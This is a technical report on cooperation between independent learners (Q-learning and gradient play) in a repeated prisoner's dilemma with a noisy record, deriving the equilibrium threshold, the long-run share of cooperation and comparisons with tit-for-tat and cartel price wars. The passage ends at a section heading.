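# Cooperation between self-interested learners in a prisoner's dilemma with a noisy record of past cooperation

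## The prisoner's dilemma, repetition and learning agents

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. In the version treated here, two agents play the game repeatedly. Before each round, both see a two-valued signal, the record, which indicates with some chance of error whether both cooperated in the previous round. Arslan and Yüksel (2015) introduced this version in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* as a small test case for a learning algorithm. Zhang, Ren and Li (2021) later ran a different kind of learner on it in *Gradient play in stochastic games*.

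### The one-shot game

The numerical examples all use the following payoffs to the agent that chooses the row. The other agent's payoffs mirror them.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 2 | 0 |

Cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives the other agent 2. More generally, with cost c and benefit b, mutual cooperation gives each agent b − c, a lone defector gets b, a lone cooperator gets −c, and mutual defection gives each agent 0. Payoffs that do not come from a fixed cost and benefit are usually written as T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector, with T > R > P > S. Arslan and Yüksel use the numbers in the table. Zhang, Ren and Li subtract 2 from each, which does not affect the analysis because it lowers the total payoff from every course of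 action by the same amount.

Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q. The agent's expected payoff is then 2q − p. It receives 2 whenever the other cooperates and pays 1 whenever it cooperates itself, and its own choice enters only as a cost. So defecting is better by exactly 1 against a cooperator, against a defector, and against anything in between. Game theorists call such an action dominant. (The margin need not be constant in other prisoner's dilemmas. With the textbook payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Garrido-Merchán (2026) uses in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Dominance only needs T > R and P > S.)

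A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can raise its own payoff by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The equilibrium is strict if any such change lowers the payoff of the player who makes it. Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium of the one-shot game, since a player who switches to cooperating gets −1 instead of 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since a player who switches to defecting gets 2 instead of 1. A strict equilibrium never involves randomising, because a player who mixes two actions in equilibrium must get the same payoff from each, and could therefore switch to just one of them at no loss. Strictness matters for learning because an agent can drift away from a non-strict equilibrium without lowering its payoff, and then has no incentive to return.

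### Repetition and discounting

If the same two agents meet again, a later action can depend on an earlier one, and defecting now may have a price later. Whether it does depends on how the agents value later rounds. Let x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on be an agent's payoffs in successive rounds. Its total discounted payoff is

x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + δ³x₃ + …

where the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. A steady payoff of 1 per round is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total, which is 2 at δ = 0.5 and 10 at δ = 0.9.

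δ can represent patience, in which case an agent with δ near 1 cares about the next round almost as much as about this one. It can also represent the probability that there will be a next round. The agent then collects the payoff of round t only if play has continued t times, which happens with probability δᵗ, so the expected total is the same sum as before. At δ = 0.9, such a match lasts ten rounds on average. If an agent discounts future payoffs and the match may also end after each round, the discount factor and the continuation probability multiply. For example, an agent that discounts by 0.95 in a match that continues with probability 0.95 behaves as if δ were about 0.9.

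The second reading is close to the original one in *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953), where play has a positive chance of stopping at every step. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* show why this keeps totals finite. If the chance of stopping is always at least s and no payoff is larger than M in absolute value, the expected total is at most M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + …, which equals M/s.

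An open-ended horizon is essential here. If both agents know which round is the last, both defect in it, because their choices cannot affect a later round. Since that outcome is settled in advance, they also have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

When a repeated game has no known last round, self-interested players can sustain cooperation. The simplest strategy that shows how is grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Against grim trigger, a defection raises the agent's payoff in the current round from 1 to 2 but lowers the best payoff it can get in every later round from 1 to 0. Defecting therefore benefits an impatient agent, which gives little weight to later rounds, but not a patient one.

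Repetition alone does not produce this effect. Garrido-Merchán emphasises that agents whose policies ignore the past can sustain only an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defection. When the other agent's future behaviour does not depend on what happens today, defecting today still gains 1 but causes no later loss.

### States and stationary policies

A policy that depends on the whole history soon becomes unmanageable. Each round has four possible outcomes, so an agent may face any of 16 histories before its third round. A policy for just the first three rounds must therefore assign an action to 21 situations (1 before the first round, 4 before the second and 16 before the third). There are more than two million such policies, even counting only those that don't randomise.

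A stochastic game replaces the history with a current state, which is one of a finite number of states. All players see the state and choose their actions at the same time. The state and the actions together determine the payoffs and the probability of each possible next state (the transition probabilities). Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe Shapley's model as the first general dynamic model of a game.

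A stationary policy gives the probability of each action in each state, regardless of the date or how the state came about. The game with a record has two states and two actions, so an agent has only four stationary policies that do not randomise: always cooperate, always defect, cooperate only when the record shows mutual cooperation, or cooperate only when it does not.

The definition of equilibrium carries over, with total discounted payoff in place of the payoff from one round. Shapley proved that an equilibrium in stationary policies exists for two players with opposed interests, and Fink later extended the result to any number of players with any payoffs, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts. The players need not cooperate in such an equilibrium, since in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it is always an equilibrium for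 both agents to defect in every state.

If some state never occurs, an agent can change what it would do there without lowering its payoff, so no equilibrium could be strict. Zhang, Ren and Li therefore assume that every state occurs with positive probability under every set of policies. An unreliable record meets this condition because either report can appear after any pair of actions.

### Why a fixed opponent leaves a one-player problem

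A second advantage of stationary policies is that an agent can treat another agent that follows one as part of its environment. Suppose the other agent cooperates with probability q in the current state. The agent's expected payoff this round is then 2q − 1 if it cooperates and 2q if it defects. The probability of each next state is q times its probability when the other cooperates, plus 1 − q times its probability when the other defects. The expected payoff and these probabilities depend only on the current state and the agent's own action.

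That defines a Markov decision problem, the standard model of a single decision-maker whose actions affect both its present payoff and its future situation. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, states the equivalence for any stochastic game in which all players but one keep their stationary policies fixed. Zhang, Ren and Li call this the agent's "averaged" problem because it averages over the other player's actions.

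Tit-for-tat, the policy of copying the other player's last action, is an example small enough to solve by hand. The state is the agent's own previous action, because tit-for-tat will play that next. If δ = 0.9 and tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, cooperating forever is worth 10. Defecting once and then cooperating yields 2, then −1, then 1 in every later round, which is worth 2 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 9.2. Defecting forever yields 2 in the first round and 0 afterwards, so the best reply is to cooperate. At δ = 0.4 the same three courses are worth about 1.67, 1.87 and 2, so the best reply is to defect forever. The calculation doesn't use the other player's aims or reasoning. Garrido-Merchán makes the same reduction with other payoffs and solves the resulting problem by ordinary dynamic programming, the step-by-step method for one-player problems.

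A Markov decision problem always has an optimal policy that is stationary and does not randomise. This makes it much easier to check for an equilibrium in the game with a record. With the other agent's policy fixed, it is enough to compare the agent's current policy with the four policies listed above. If none of the four does better, no policy that uses the full history or randomises does better either.

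### Equilibrium and learning

When cooperation is an equilibrium, agents that already cooperate have no reason to stop. But agents that start out behaving differently and learn from experience may never come to cooperate.

Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, illustrate the gap with a classroom game. Each student picks a number from 0 to 100, and the student closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. In experiments the average is around 30, so the winning number is about 20, and a student who reasons all the way to 0 loses. When the students play repeatedly and see the results, their picks move down towards the equilibrium. Unlike this game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma may have both a cooperative equilibrium and a defecting one, in which case where the agents begin and how they adjust also matter.

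This report studies two kinds of independent learner. An independent learner improves its own policy from its own payoffs and the observed state, without a model of how the other agent learns.

Gradient ascent works on the policy directly. The agent's policy is a list of probabilities, one for each state s, and p(s) is the probability of cooperating there. The agent works out how its total discounted payoff would change if it raised each p(s) slightly, moves every p(s) a small step in the direction that increases the total, and cuts the result back to 0 or 1 if the step overshoots. The slope has a simple form, which follows from a result known as the policy gradient theorem:

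slope in p(s) = d(s)/(1 − δ) × [Q(s, cooperate) − Q(s, defect)]

Here Q(s, a) is the total payoff the agent expects if it takes action a in state s now and follows its current policy afterwards. The weight d(s) is the share of time spent in state s, discounted like the payoffs. So the agent shifts towards the action with the higher total, and it shifts faster in states that come up often. In the one-shot game the expected payoff is 2q − p, so the slope in p is −1 everywhere and gradient ascent leads to defection from any starting point. Zhang, Ren and Li call the procedure gradient play when all agents follow it at once.

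Q-learning works on estimates of value, and the policy follows from them. The agent keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each state and action, its estimate of the total it will get by taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each round, in which it took action a in state s, received payoff r and saw the next state s′, it corrects one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + δ × (largest entry for s′)]

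The step size α sets how far the new observation moves the old estimate. With a table of zeros and α = 0.5, a first round of mutual cooperation moves one entry from 0 to 0.5. The agent usually takes the action with the larger entry, but occasionally tries another at random so that every entry keeps being updated. It doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or that another agent exists. Against tit-for-tat at δ = 0.9, the entries for the state in which tit-for-tat is about to cooperate would approach the values calculated above, 10 for cooperating and 9.2 for defecting. Arslan and Yüksel give the conditions for this kind of convergence: the other agents' policies stay constant, the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

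The first condition fails as soon as both agents learn. Each faces a decision problem whose payoffs and transition probabilities shift as the other's policy changes, so an estimate that was accurate a hundred rounds ago may no longer describe the opponent's current policy. Arslan and Yüksel point to a known example in which agents using Q-learning oscillate persistently, and Zhang, Ren and Li note that gradient play can fail to converge even in games with no state.

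## The game with a record of mutual cooperation, and when cooperating is an equilibrium

In Arslan and Yüksel's game, the state is the record itself. Call it good when it reports mutual cooperation and bad when it does not. After each round, chance sets the next record, which is wrong with probability ε:

| Actions this round | Chance that the next record is good | Chance that the next record is bad |
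| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 1 − ε | ε |
| One or both defect | ε | 1 − ε |

The first record has no earlier round to report, so Arslan and Yüksel make it good or bad with equal probability.

The payoffs are the same whether the record is good or bad, so the record matters only if at least one agent responds to it.

Errors aside, the record is bad after three of the four possible outcomes, so it doesn't show who defected or whether both did. It also covers only one round, so a hundred rounds of cooperation produce the same record as one.

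An agent knows more than the record shows, because it can work out the other agent's last action from its own payoff (2, 1, 0 or −1). But this is no use against an agent that responds only to the record, because once the record is known, that agent's last action does not help predict its next one.

Each agent has four policies that do not randomise:

| Policy | After a good record | After a bad record |
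| --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Conditional cooperation | Cooperate | Defect |
| Reversed conditional cooperation | Defect | Cooperate |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect |

Each agent has four policies, so there are sixteen pairs. Arslan and Yüksel state that if both agents are patient enough and the error probability is small enough, exactly two pairs are equilibria, one in which both agents cooperate conditionally and one in which both always defect. They don't give exact thresholds, and neither do Zhang, Ren and Li, who in *Gradient play in stochastic games* require only that δ be close to 1 and ε close to 0. The exact condition can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

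### What a good record is worth

Suppose both agents cooperate conditionally. After a good record they both cooperate, each gets R, and the next record is good with probability 1 − ε. After a bad record they both defect, each gets P, and the next record is good only if an error occurs, which has probability ε. Write V(good) and V(bad) for the total discounted payoff that an agent expects from each starting record. Then

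V(good) = R + δ × [(1 − ε) × V(good) + ε × V(bad)]

V(bad) = P + δ × [ε × V(good) + (1 − ε) × V(bad)]

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one gives

V(good) − V(bad) = (R − P) + δ(1 − 2ε) × [V(good) − V(bad)]

The factor δ(1 − 2ε) is the effective discount factor κ. Solving for the difference gives

V(good) − V(bad) = (R − P)/(1 − κ)

The factor κ comes from comparing two copies of the game, one starting from a good record and the other from a bad one. In the first round their payoffs differ by R − P. In the second round the record is good with probability 1 − ε in one copy and ε in the other, so the expected payoffs differ by (1 − 2ε)(R − P). Each further round multiplies the gap by 1 − 2ε, because errors gradually erase the effect of the starting record. Discounting also multiplies it by δ each round, so the discounted gap shrinks by a factor of κ = δ(1 − 2ε) per round. The total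 difference is therefore (R − P)(1 + κ + κ² + …) = (R − P)/(1 − κ).

For example, if δ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and the payoffs are 2, 1, 0 and −1, then κ = 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and a good record is worth 1/0.24, or about 4.17, more than a bad one. Solving the two equations gives V(good) ≈ 12.08 and V(bad) ≈ 7.92.

### The price of a defection

Now suppose the record is good and one agent considers defecting. The other agent is about to cooperate, so a defection pays T instead of R, a gain of T − R. It also cuts the chance of a good record next round from 1 − ε to ε, a drop of 1 − 2ε. A good record is worth (R − P)/(1 − κ) more than a bad one, and the loss arrives one round later, so it comes to

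δ(1 − 2ε) × (R − P)/(1 − κ) = κ(R − P)/(1 − κ)

The margin against defecting is the loss minus the gain:

margin = κ(R − P)/(1 − κ) − (T − R)

Cooperating is a best reply as long as the margin is not negative. Multiplying through by 1 − κ turns this into κ(R − P) ≥ (1 − κ)(T − R), and collecting the terms in κ gives κ(T − P) ≥ T − R. So the condition is

κ = δ(1 − 2ε) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With a benefit b and a cost c, the right-hand side is c/b.

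After a bad record, the other agent will defect, so the next record will be good with probability ε whatever this agent does. Cooperating would give this agent S instead of P and change nothing later, so defecting is strictly better, by P − S. With the numerical payoffs, this difference is 1 for every discount factor and error probability.

These comparisons cover only a single departure from conditional cooperation, after which the agent goes back to it. That is enough. Suppose some plan with several departures did better. Its last departure is a single departure followed by conditional cooperation, which doesn't help, so the agent could drop it at no loss. The same then holds for the one before, and so on until none are left. (A plan with endless departures is no exception, because discounting makes the distant ones negligible.)

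Comparing all four policies directly gives the same answer. At δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, an agent that faces a conditional cooperator can expect these totals:

| The agent's own policy | Total from a good record | Total from a bad record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional cooperation | 12.08 | 7.92 |
| Always defect | 5.80 | 3.80 |
| Always cooperate | 4.17 | −4.17 |
| Reversed conditional cooperation | −11.30 | −14.30 |

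Conditional cooperation is the best strategy from either record, so it remains an equilibrium however the game sets the first record. Permanent defection earns 2 whenever the record is good, but that happens too rarely to make up for the lost cooperation. Unconditional cooperation does worse still, because the agent loses payoff by cooperating even while the other agent defects.

If κ is above the threshold, the equilibrium is strict. Zhang, Ren and Li prove that in any strict equilibrium, every action other than the one the agent takes has a strictly lower total in every state. Here it is lower by the margin after a good record and by P − S after a bad one. If κ equals the threshold, an agent with a good record is indifferent between its two actions, so the equilibrium is not strict.

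The threshold does not depend on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. An agent deciding whether to defect after a good record compares T with R now and R with P later, and it never cooperates with a defector in either comparison. S therefore doesn't affect whether conditional cooperation is an equilibrium, but it does matter once the agents are learning and can't count on each other to cooperate.

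### Permanent defection and the other pairs

Permanent defection by both agents is an equilibrium for every δ and every ε. If the other agent always defects, cooperating lowers an agent's current payoff by P − S and brings no later gain, because it cannot make the next record more likely to be good and the other agent would defect even after a good record. The equilibrium is strict for the same reason.

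To check Arslan and Yüksel's count of two, it is enough to find the best reply to each of the four policies, using the numerical payoffs:

| The other agent's policy | Best reply if κ is above 1/2 | Best reply if κ is below 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | Always defect | Always defect |
| Conditional cooperation | Conditional cooperation | Always defect |
| Reversed conditional cooperation | Always defect | Always defect |
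| Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |

An agent that always cooperates does not respond to the record, so defecting against it brings no later loss. Defecting against reversed conditional cooperation even improves the defector's prospects, because the other agent cooperates when the record is bad. Only a conditional cooperator gives its partner a reason to cooperate. In an equilibrium, each policy is a best reply to the other. Above the threshold, exactly two of the sixteen pairs of policies are equilibria. Below it, the only equilibrium is permanent defection by both agents.

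Below the threshold, randomising does not help either. Suppose the other agent cooperates with probability q in the current state. Cooperating lowers this agent's immediate payoff by 1. It improves the odds of a good record only if the other agent also cooperates, so the benefit is κ times q times the extra value of a good record. That product is largest under conditional cooperation, where the other agent always cooperates after a good record (making q equal to 1) and never after a bad one (making a good record as valuable as possible). So if conditional cooperation cannot make cooperating worthwhile, no other policy that responds only to the record can.

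Above the threshold, there are also equilibria in which the agents randomise, which the count of two leaves out. In one of them, both agents cooperate with probability p after a good record and never after a bad one. An agent is willing to randomise only if cooperating and defecting give it the same total, so the value of a good record can be calculated as if the agent were going to defect. A good record is then worth 2p more than a bad one, because the other agent cooperates with probability p, which gives the agent 2. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and adds κ × p × 2p later, so p must satisfy 2κp² = 1. At δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, p is about 0.81. If the other agent is slightly more likely than this to cooperate, cooperating is strictly better, and if it is slightly less likely, defecting is. The equilibrium is therefore fragile, but it gives a first idea of how likely two learners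 must be to cooperate at the start if they are to learn to cooperate.

### The perfect record and grim trigger

With ε = 0 the record is always right and κ equals δ. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

This is also the condition for grim trigger to be an equilibrium. An agent facing grim trigger gets R/(1 − δ) if it cooperates forever. If it defects, the best it can get is T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Comparing the two totals gives the same threshold.

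The match arises because two conditional cooperators who start from a good record that is never wrong play exactly as they would under grim trigger. They cooperate until someone defects. The record then turns bad, both agents defect, and their defections keep the record bad permanently. This happens even though each agent remembers only the current record.

Under Arslan and Yüksel's rule for the first record, half of all matches begin with a bad record. If the record then contains no errors, two conditional cooperators in those matches will defect forever, even though neither provoked the other. With errors, the record eventually shows cooperation by mistake, which ends the spell of defection, but errors also end each spell of cooperation.

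### How patient, and how accurate

With the payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1, the threshold is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 1/2. The table below gives the smallest discount factor δ at which conditional cooperation is an equilibrium. It also gives the average length of the match, 1/(1 − δ) rounds, if δ is interpreted as the probability of continuing. The last column shows the margin against defecting at δ = 0.95.

| Error probability ε | Smallest δ | Average match length at that δ | Margin at δ = 0.95 |
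| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 2.0 rounds | 18.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.510 | 2.0 rounds | 12.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.556 | 2.3 rounds | 4.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.625 | 2.7 rounds | 2.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.833 | 6.0 rounds | 0.33 |
| 0.24 | 0.962 | 26.0 rounds | −0.02 |
| 0.25 | none | none | −0.10 |

Small errors barely raise the patience needed for cooperation, but they remove much of the safety margin. A 1% error probability raises the smallest δ that supports cooperation from 0.5 to about 0.51, but at δ = 0.95 it reduces the safety margin by nearly a third.

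At δ = 0.95, cooperation is an equilibrium up to an error probability of about 0.237. A higher δ raises that limit only slightly. Since δ is below 1, κ is always below 1 − 2ε, so when ε is 1/4 or more, κ is below 1/2 and cooperation is not an equilibrium at any δ.

Patience cannot always sustain cooperation when the record is unreliable. With a perfect record, a defection ends cooperation forever, and a sufficiently patient agent loses more from that than it gains by defecting once. An unreliable record makes the loss temporary. As δ approaches 1, the expected loss κ(R − P)/(1 − κ) approaches (R − P)(1 − 2ε)/(2ε), which is finite. With R − P = 1, a defector loses the equivalent of at most 49 rounds of mutual cooperation at ε = 0.01, and at most 4 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.25 it loses at most one round, which equals its immediate gain from defecting.

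The accuracy that cooperation needs also depends on how much it is worth. With benefit b and cost c, the condition κ ≥ c/b can hold for some discount factor only if ε is below (1 − c/b)/2. If the benefit is twice the cost, that limit is 0.25, and if it is ten times the cost, 0.45. Looked at the other way round, an error probability of 0.3 calls for a benefit of more than 2.5 times the cost. (The textbook payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 happen to give the same threshold as the numbers used here, because (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) is also 1/2.)

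Arslan and Yüksel allow each agent its own discount factor. The derivation then applies to each agent separately, so whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium depends on the less patient agent. At ε = 0.1, an agent with δ = 0.6 falls short of the required 0.625 and will defect even against a conditional cooperator. The best reply to permanent defection is to defect permanently, even for a partner with δ = 0.99.

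All this assumes that ε is below 1/2, so the record is right more often than wrong. At ε = 1/2 the record is pure noise and κ is 0. Above 1/2, agents can infer the opposite of what is recorded. A record with ε = 0.9 is therefore as useful as one with ε = 0.1, but the policy that sustains cooperation responds to it in the opposite way.

### Unequal errors

A record need not make both kinds of mistake equally often. A false alarm is a bad record after both agents cooperated, and a missed defection is a good record after at least one of them defected. Write f for the probability of a false alarm and m for that of a missed defection. If both agents cooperate conditionally,

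V(good) = R + δ × [(1 − f) × V(good) + f × V(bad)]

V(bad) = P + δ × [m × V(good) + (1 − m) × V(bad)]

Subtracting as before gives a difference of (R − P)/(1 − κ), where κ is now δ(1 − f − m). Defecting after a good record lowers the chance of another good record from 1 − f to m, a drop of 1 − f − m, so the same κ appears in the loss from defecting. The condition is therefore still κ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), with 1 − 2ε in κ replaced by one minus the sum of the false-alarm and missed-defection rates.

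The incentive to cooperate depends only on the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates, which has to be below 1/2 with the numerical payoffs. A record that never raises a false alarm but misses 40% of defections requires δ of at least 0.833, and so does a record that catches every defection but raises a false alarm after 40% of cooperative rounds. This is because a false alarm reduces the reward for cooperating, a missed defection reduces the penalty for defecting, and the incentive depends on the gap between the two. The two records lead to very different amounts of cooperation, though. Conditional cooperators who start from a good record never stop cooperating with the first kind, but with the second kind they stop permanently after the first false alarm.

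That sum holds only if the record is equally likely to miss one defection or two, but a single defection might be harder to detect. Let m₁ be the chance that the record misses a lone defection and m₂ the chance that it misses a joint one. After a bad record both agents defect, so the extra value of a good record depends on m₂ and equals (R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − f − m₂)). An agent that defects after a good record does so alone, so it loses δ(1 − f − m₁) times that value. With δ = 0.95 and f = m₂ = 0.1, the margin falls from 2.17 when the record misses 10% of lone defections, as before, to about 1.38 when it misses 30%.

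After a bad record, defecting is no longer automatically the better choice if lone defections are easier to miss than joint ones. An agent that cooperates alone then raises the chance of a good record from m₂ to m₁. In the example, this adds 0.95 × 0.2 × 4.17, or about 0.79, to its expected future payoff but lowers its immediate payoff by 1, so defecting is still better.

### The published parameters

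Zhang, Ren and Li report the margin after a good record for three error probabilities at δ = 0.95. All three satisfy the condition for cooperation comfortably. The formula above gives much smaller margins than the paper does, though:

| Error probability ε | κ | Margin from the formula | Value in the paper | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.760 | 2.167 | 433.3 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 0.855 | 4.897 | 979.3 | 200 |
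| 0.01 | 0.931 | 12.493 | 2498.6 | 200 |

The paper defines the quantity as the shortfall in an agent's total payoff when it takes the wrong action in a given state, which is the same as the margin derived here. Zhang, Ren and Li subtract 2 from every payoff, but this doesn't change the difference between two totals. That difference cannot be 433.3 in this game, because at δ = 0.95 every total under the original payoffs lies between −20 and 40, so no two totals can differ by more than 60.

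The same definition has a weighted version, which multiplies the margin by d(s)/(1 − δ), the discounted number of rounds spent in the state. If the first record is good or bad with equal probability, this weight is 10 for a good record, and the weighted margin at ε = 0.1 is 21.67. The value in the paper is still 20 times as large. The published figures are 200 times the unweighted margin in all three rows, so their absolute size is wrong, but they rank the error probabilities correctly and in the right proportions.

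A more serious problem is that cooperation is not an equilibrium in Arslan and Yüksel's simulation, whatever the discount factor. Both the preprint and the journal version give payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and an error probability ε of 0.3. Neither states the discount factor δ, but κ is 0.4δ at this error probability, which is always below the threshold of 0.5.

The shortfall is substantial. Against a conditional cooperator, an agent that defects after a good record gains more than 1/3 at any discount factor. At δ = 0.95, conditional cooperation is worth 10.81 from a good record and 9.19 from a bad one, while permanent defection is worth 13.40 and 11.40. By the argument above, permanent defection is therefore the only equilibrium among policies that depend only on the record, whether or not they randomise. Yet the preprint reports that in one run at these settings the learned policies converged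 to what it calls the cooperation equilibrium, which by this calculation is not an equilibrium at the printed error probability.

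## What errors in the record cost, and how forgiveness helps

An equilibrium in which agents cooperate after a good record may still produce little cooperation. The condition κ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) means that neither agent gains by defecting after a good record, but it does not determine how often the record is good. Arslan and Yüksel do not calculate this frequency. The results below for their game are this report's own calculations from the game's definition.

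### Half of all rounds

When both agents cooperate conditionally, one false alarm starts a spell of mutual defection. Neither agent can end it alone, so it lasts until the record mistakenly shows cooperation and both agents cooperate again.

Each spell of cooperation ends with probability ε per round, and so does each spell of defection, so both last 1/ε rounds on average. In the long run the agents therefore cooperate in half of all rounds, for any ε above zero. A more accurate record only lengthens the spells, from about 10 rounds at ε = 0.1 to about 1,000 at ε = 0.001.

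Tit-for-tat has the same weakness. Romero (2011), in *Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, considers two tit-for-tat players who each misread the other's last action with probability ε. One misreading sets off an echo, in which the players take turns defecting on each other. A second can restore cooperation or leave both players defecting until another misreading. For any ε above zero, they spend a quarter of the time both cooperating, a quarter both defecting and half in the echo, and they earn half the cooperative payoff on average. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, had already shown that even arbitrarily low noise drastically worsens tit-for-tat's performance. Conditional cooperators at least avoid the echo, because both see the same record and always switch together.

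If the two kinds of error have different probabilities, the share changes. Let g be the long-run share of rounds with a good record. Spells of cooperation must end as often as they begin, so g × f = (1 − g) × m, where f is the false-alarm rate and m the missed-defection rate. This gives

g = m/(f + m)

Suppose the false-alarm rate f is 0.02 and the missed-defection rate m is 0.18. The agents then cooperate in 90% of rounds, compared with 10% if the two rates are swapped. The incentive to cooperate is the same in both cases because the rates have the same sum. Cooperation can therefore increase greatly without a more accurate record, if false alarms become less frequent and missed defections become more frequent by the same amount.

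### The payoff, and the order of limits

The long-run share understates what agents earn in a short match that starts from a good record, since the match may end before the first false alarm. To compare matches of different lengths, multiply the total discounted payoff by 1 − δ, which turns it into an average per round. (A steady payoff of x has a total of x/(1 − δ), so its average is x.)

The equation for V(good) can be written as

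V(good) = R + δV(good) − δε × [V(good) − V(bad)]

Moving δV(good) to the left and using V(good) − V(bad) = (R − P)/(1 − κ) gives the payoff per round after reported cooperation:

(1 − δ)V(good) = R − δε(R − P)/(1 − κ)

With the numerical payoffs and δ = 0.95, this payoff is about 0.60 at ε = 0.1, 0.67 at ε = 0.05 and 0.86 at ε = 0.01, compared with 1 under full cooperation. An error probability of 1% barely affects the patience needed for cooperation, but it reduces the agents' payoff by about 14%.

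The loss depends on how many errors the agents can expect before the match ends. At δ = 0.95 the first round has 19 successors on average, each with its own record, so the expected number of wrong records is 19ε. In general it is n = δε/(1 − δ), and the formula above becomes

payoff per round = R − (R − P) × n/(1 + 2n)

If n is small, most matches finish without an error. At δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, for example, n is 0.19, and 84% of matches end before the first false alarm. If n is large, the agents go through many spells of both kinds and the payoff approaches the midpoint between R and P. The table gives the payoff per round from a good record.

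| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| δ = 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| δ = 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| δ = 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The payoff tends to R = 1 along each row, as errors become rarer and patience stays fixed, but to (R + P)/2 = 0.5 down each column, as the agents become more patient and the error rate stays fixed. When agents are very patient and the record is very accurate, the payoff therefore depends on which of the two is closer to its limit.

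The effect of a high δ also depends on whether agents are patient or rounds are short. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) separates the effect of a lower interest rate from that of a shorter period between actions. The two are equivalent when monitoring is perfect, but need not be when it is imperfect. In the game with a record, suppose that errors occur at a fixed rate per hour. Shortening the rounds then lowers ε and 1 − δ together, n settles at a constant, and the payoff tends to a value between the two limits. If n settles at 1, for instance, the payoff tends to 2/3. If the probability of an error in each record instead stays the same as rounds get shorter, shortening them has the same effect as greater patience, and the payoff falls to 0.5.

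Starting from a good record is a favourable assumption. Arslan and Yüksel instead make the first record equally likely to be good or bad, which matches the long-run distribution under conditional cooperation. The agents therefore have an even chance of cooperating in every round, and their expected payoff is exactly (R + P)/2 per round for every δ and ε. In Arslan and Yüksel's game, a more accurate record makes conditional cooperation easier to sustain but doesn't raise its expected payoff.

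### Price wars without cheating

Economists met the same problem in the study of cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models several firms that keep their output low so that the price stays high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce. The price also depends on random swings in demand, so a low price may mean that a firm has overproduced or only that demand was weak. The firms restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger. They then start a price war, in which each firm produces its one-shot equilibrium output for a fixed number of rounds, and afterwards they all restrict output again.

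In equilibrium no firm cheats, so when the price falls, every firm knows that demand was the cause. They start a price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, a firm could overproduce without being punished later, and restraint would no longer be worthwhile. Once a price war is under way, no firm gains by holding back alone.

Conditional cooperators are in the same position. After a false alarm, both know from their own payoffs that the record is wrong, but each still defects because it expects the other to.

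Price wars in Green and Porter's model do not have to consume half of all rounds, however. If each round of restraint triggers a price war with probability G, and each war lasts N rounds, the long-run share of rounds with restraint is

1/(1 + N × G)

Their example is an industry with weekly prices, a 0.025 probability of a price war being triggered in each week of restraint, and price wars that last ten weeks. It has about one price war a year and spends 80% of its time in restraint. These values are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, which Green and Porter consider a good fit for the model.

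The same formula covers the game with a record, where G is the false-alarm rate and N is the average length of a spell of defection, 1/m. When both error rates equal ε, the share is always one half, because making errors ten times rarer also makes each spell of defection ten times longer, so N × G stays at 1. In the cartel, the firms set the length of a war separately from the trigger probability. With ten-week wars, cutting the trigger probability from 0.025 to 0.0025 would raise the share from 80% to about 98%.

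Unforgiving conditional cooperators punish for much longer than they need to. Let D be the cost of a bad report to an agent, in lost future payoff. A defection raises the chance of a bad report by 1 − 2ε, so deterring it requires

(1 − 2ε) × D ≥ T − R

But each round of cooperation also produces a bad report with probability ε, so the payoff per round is R − εD. The agents would therefore do best with the smallest D that still deters defection. At δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, this minimum is 1.25, whereas D under conditional cooperation is 3.96. The gap is wider at ε = 0.01, where the minimum is 1.02 and D under conditional cooperation is 13.8.

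### Forgiving some bad reports

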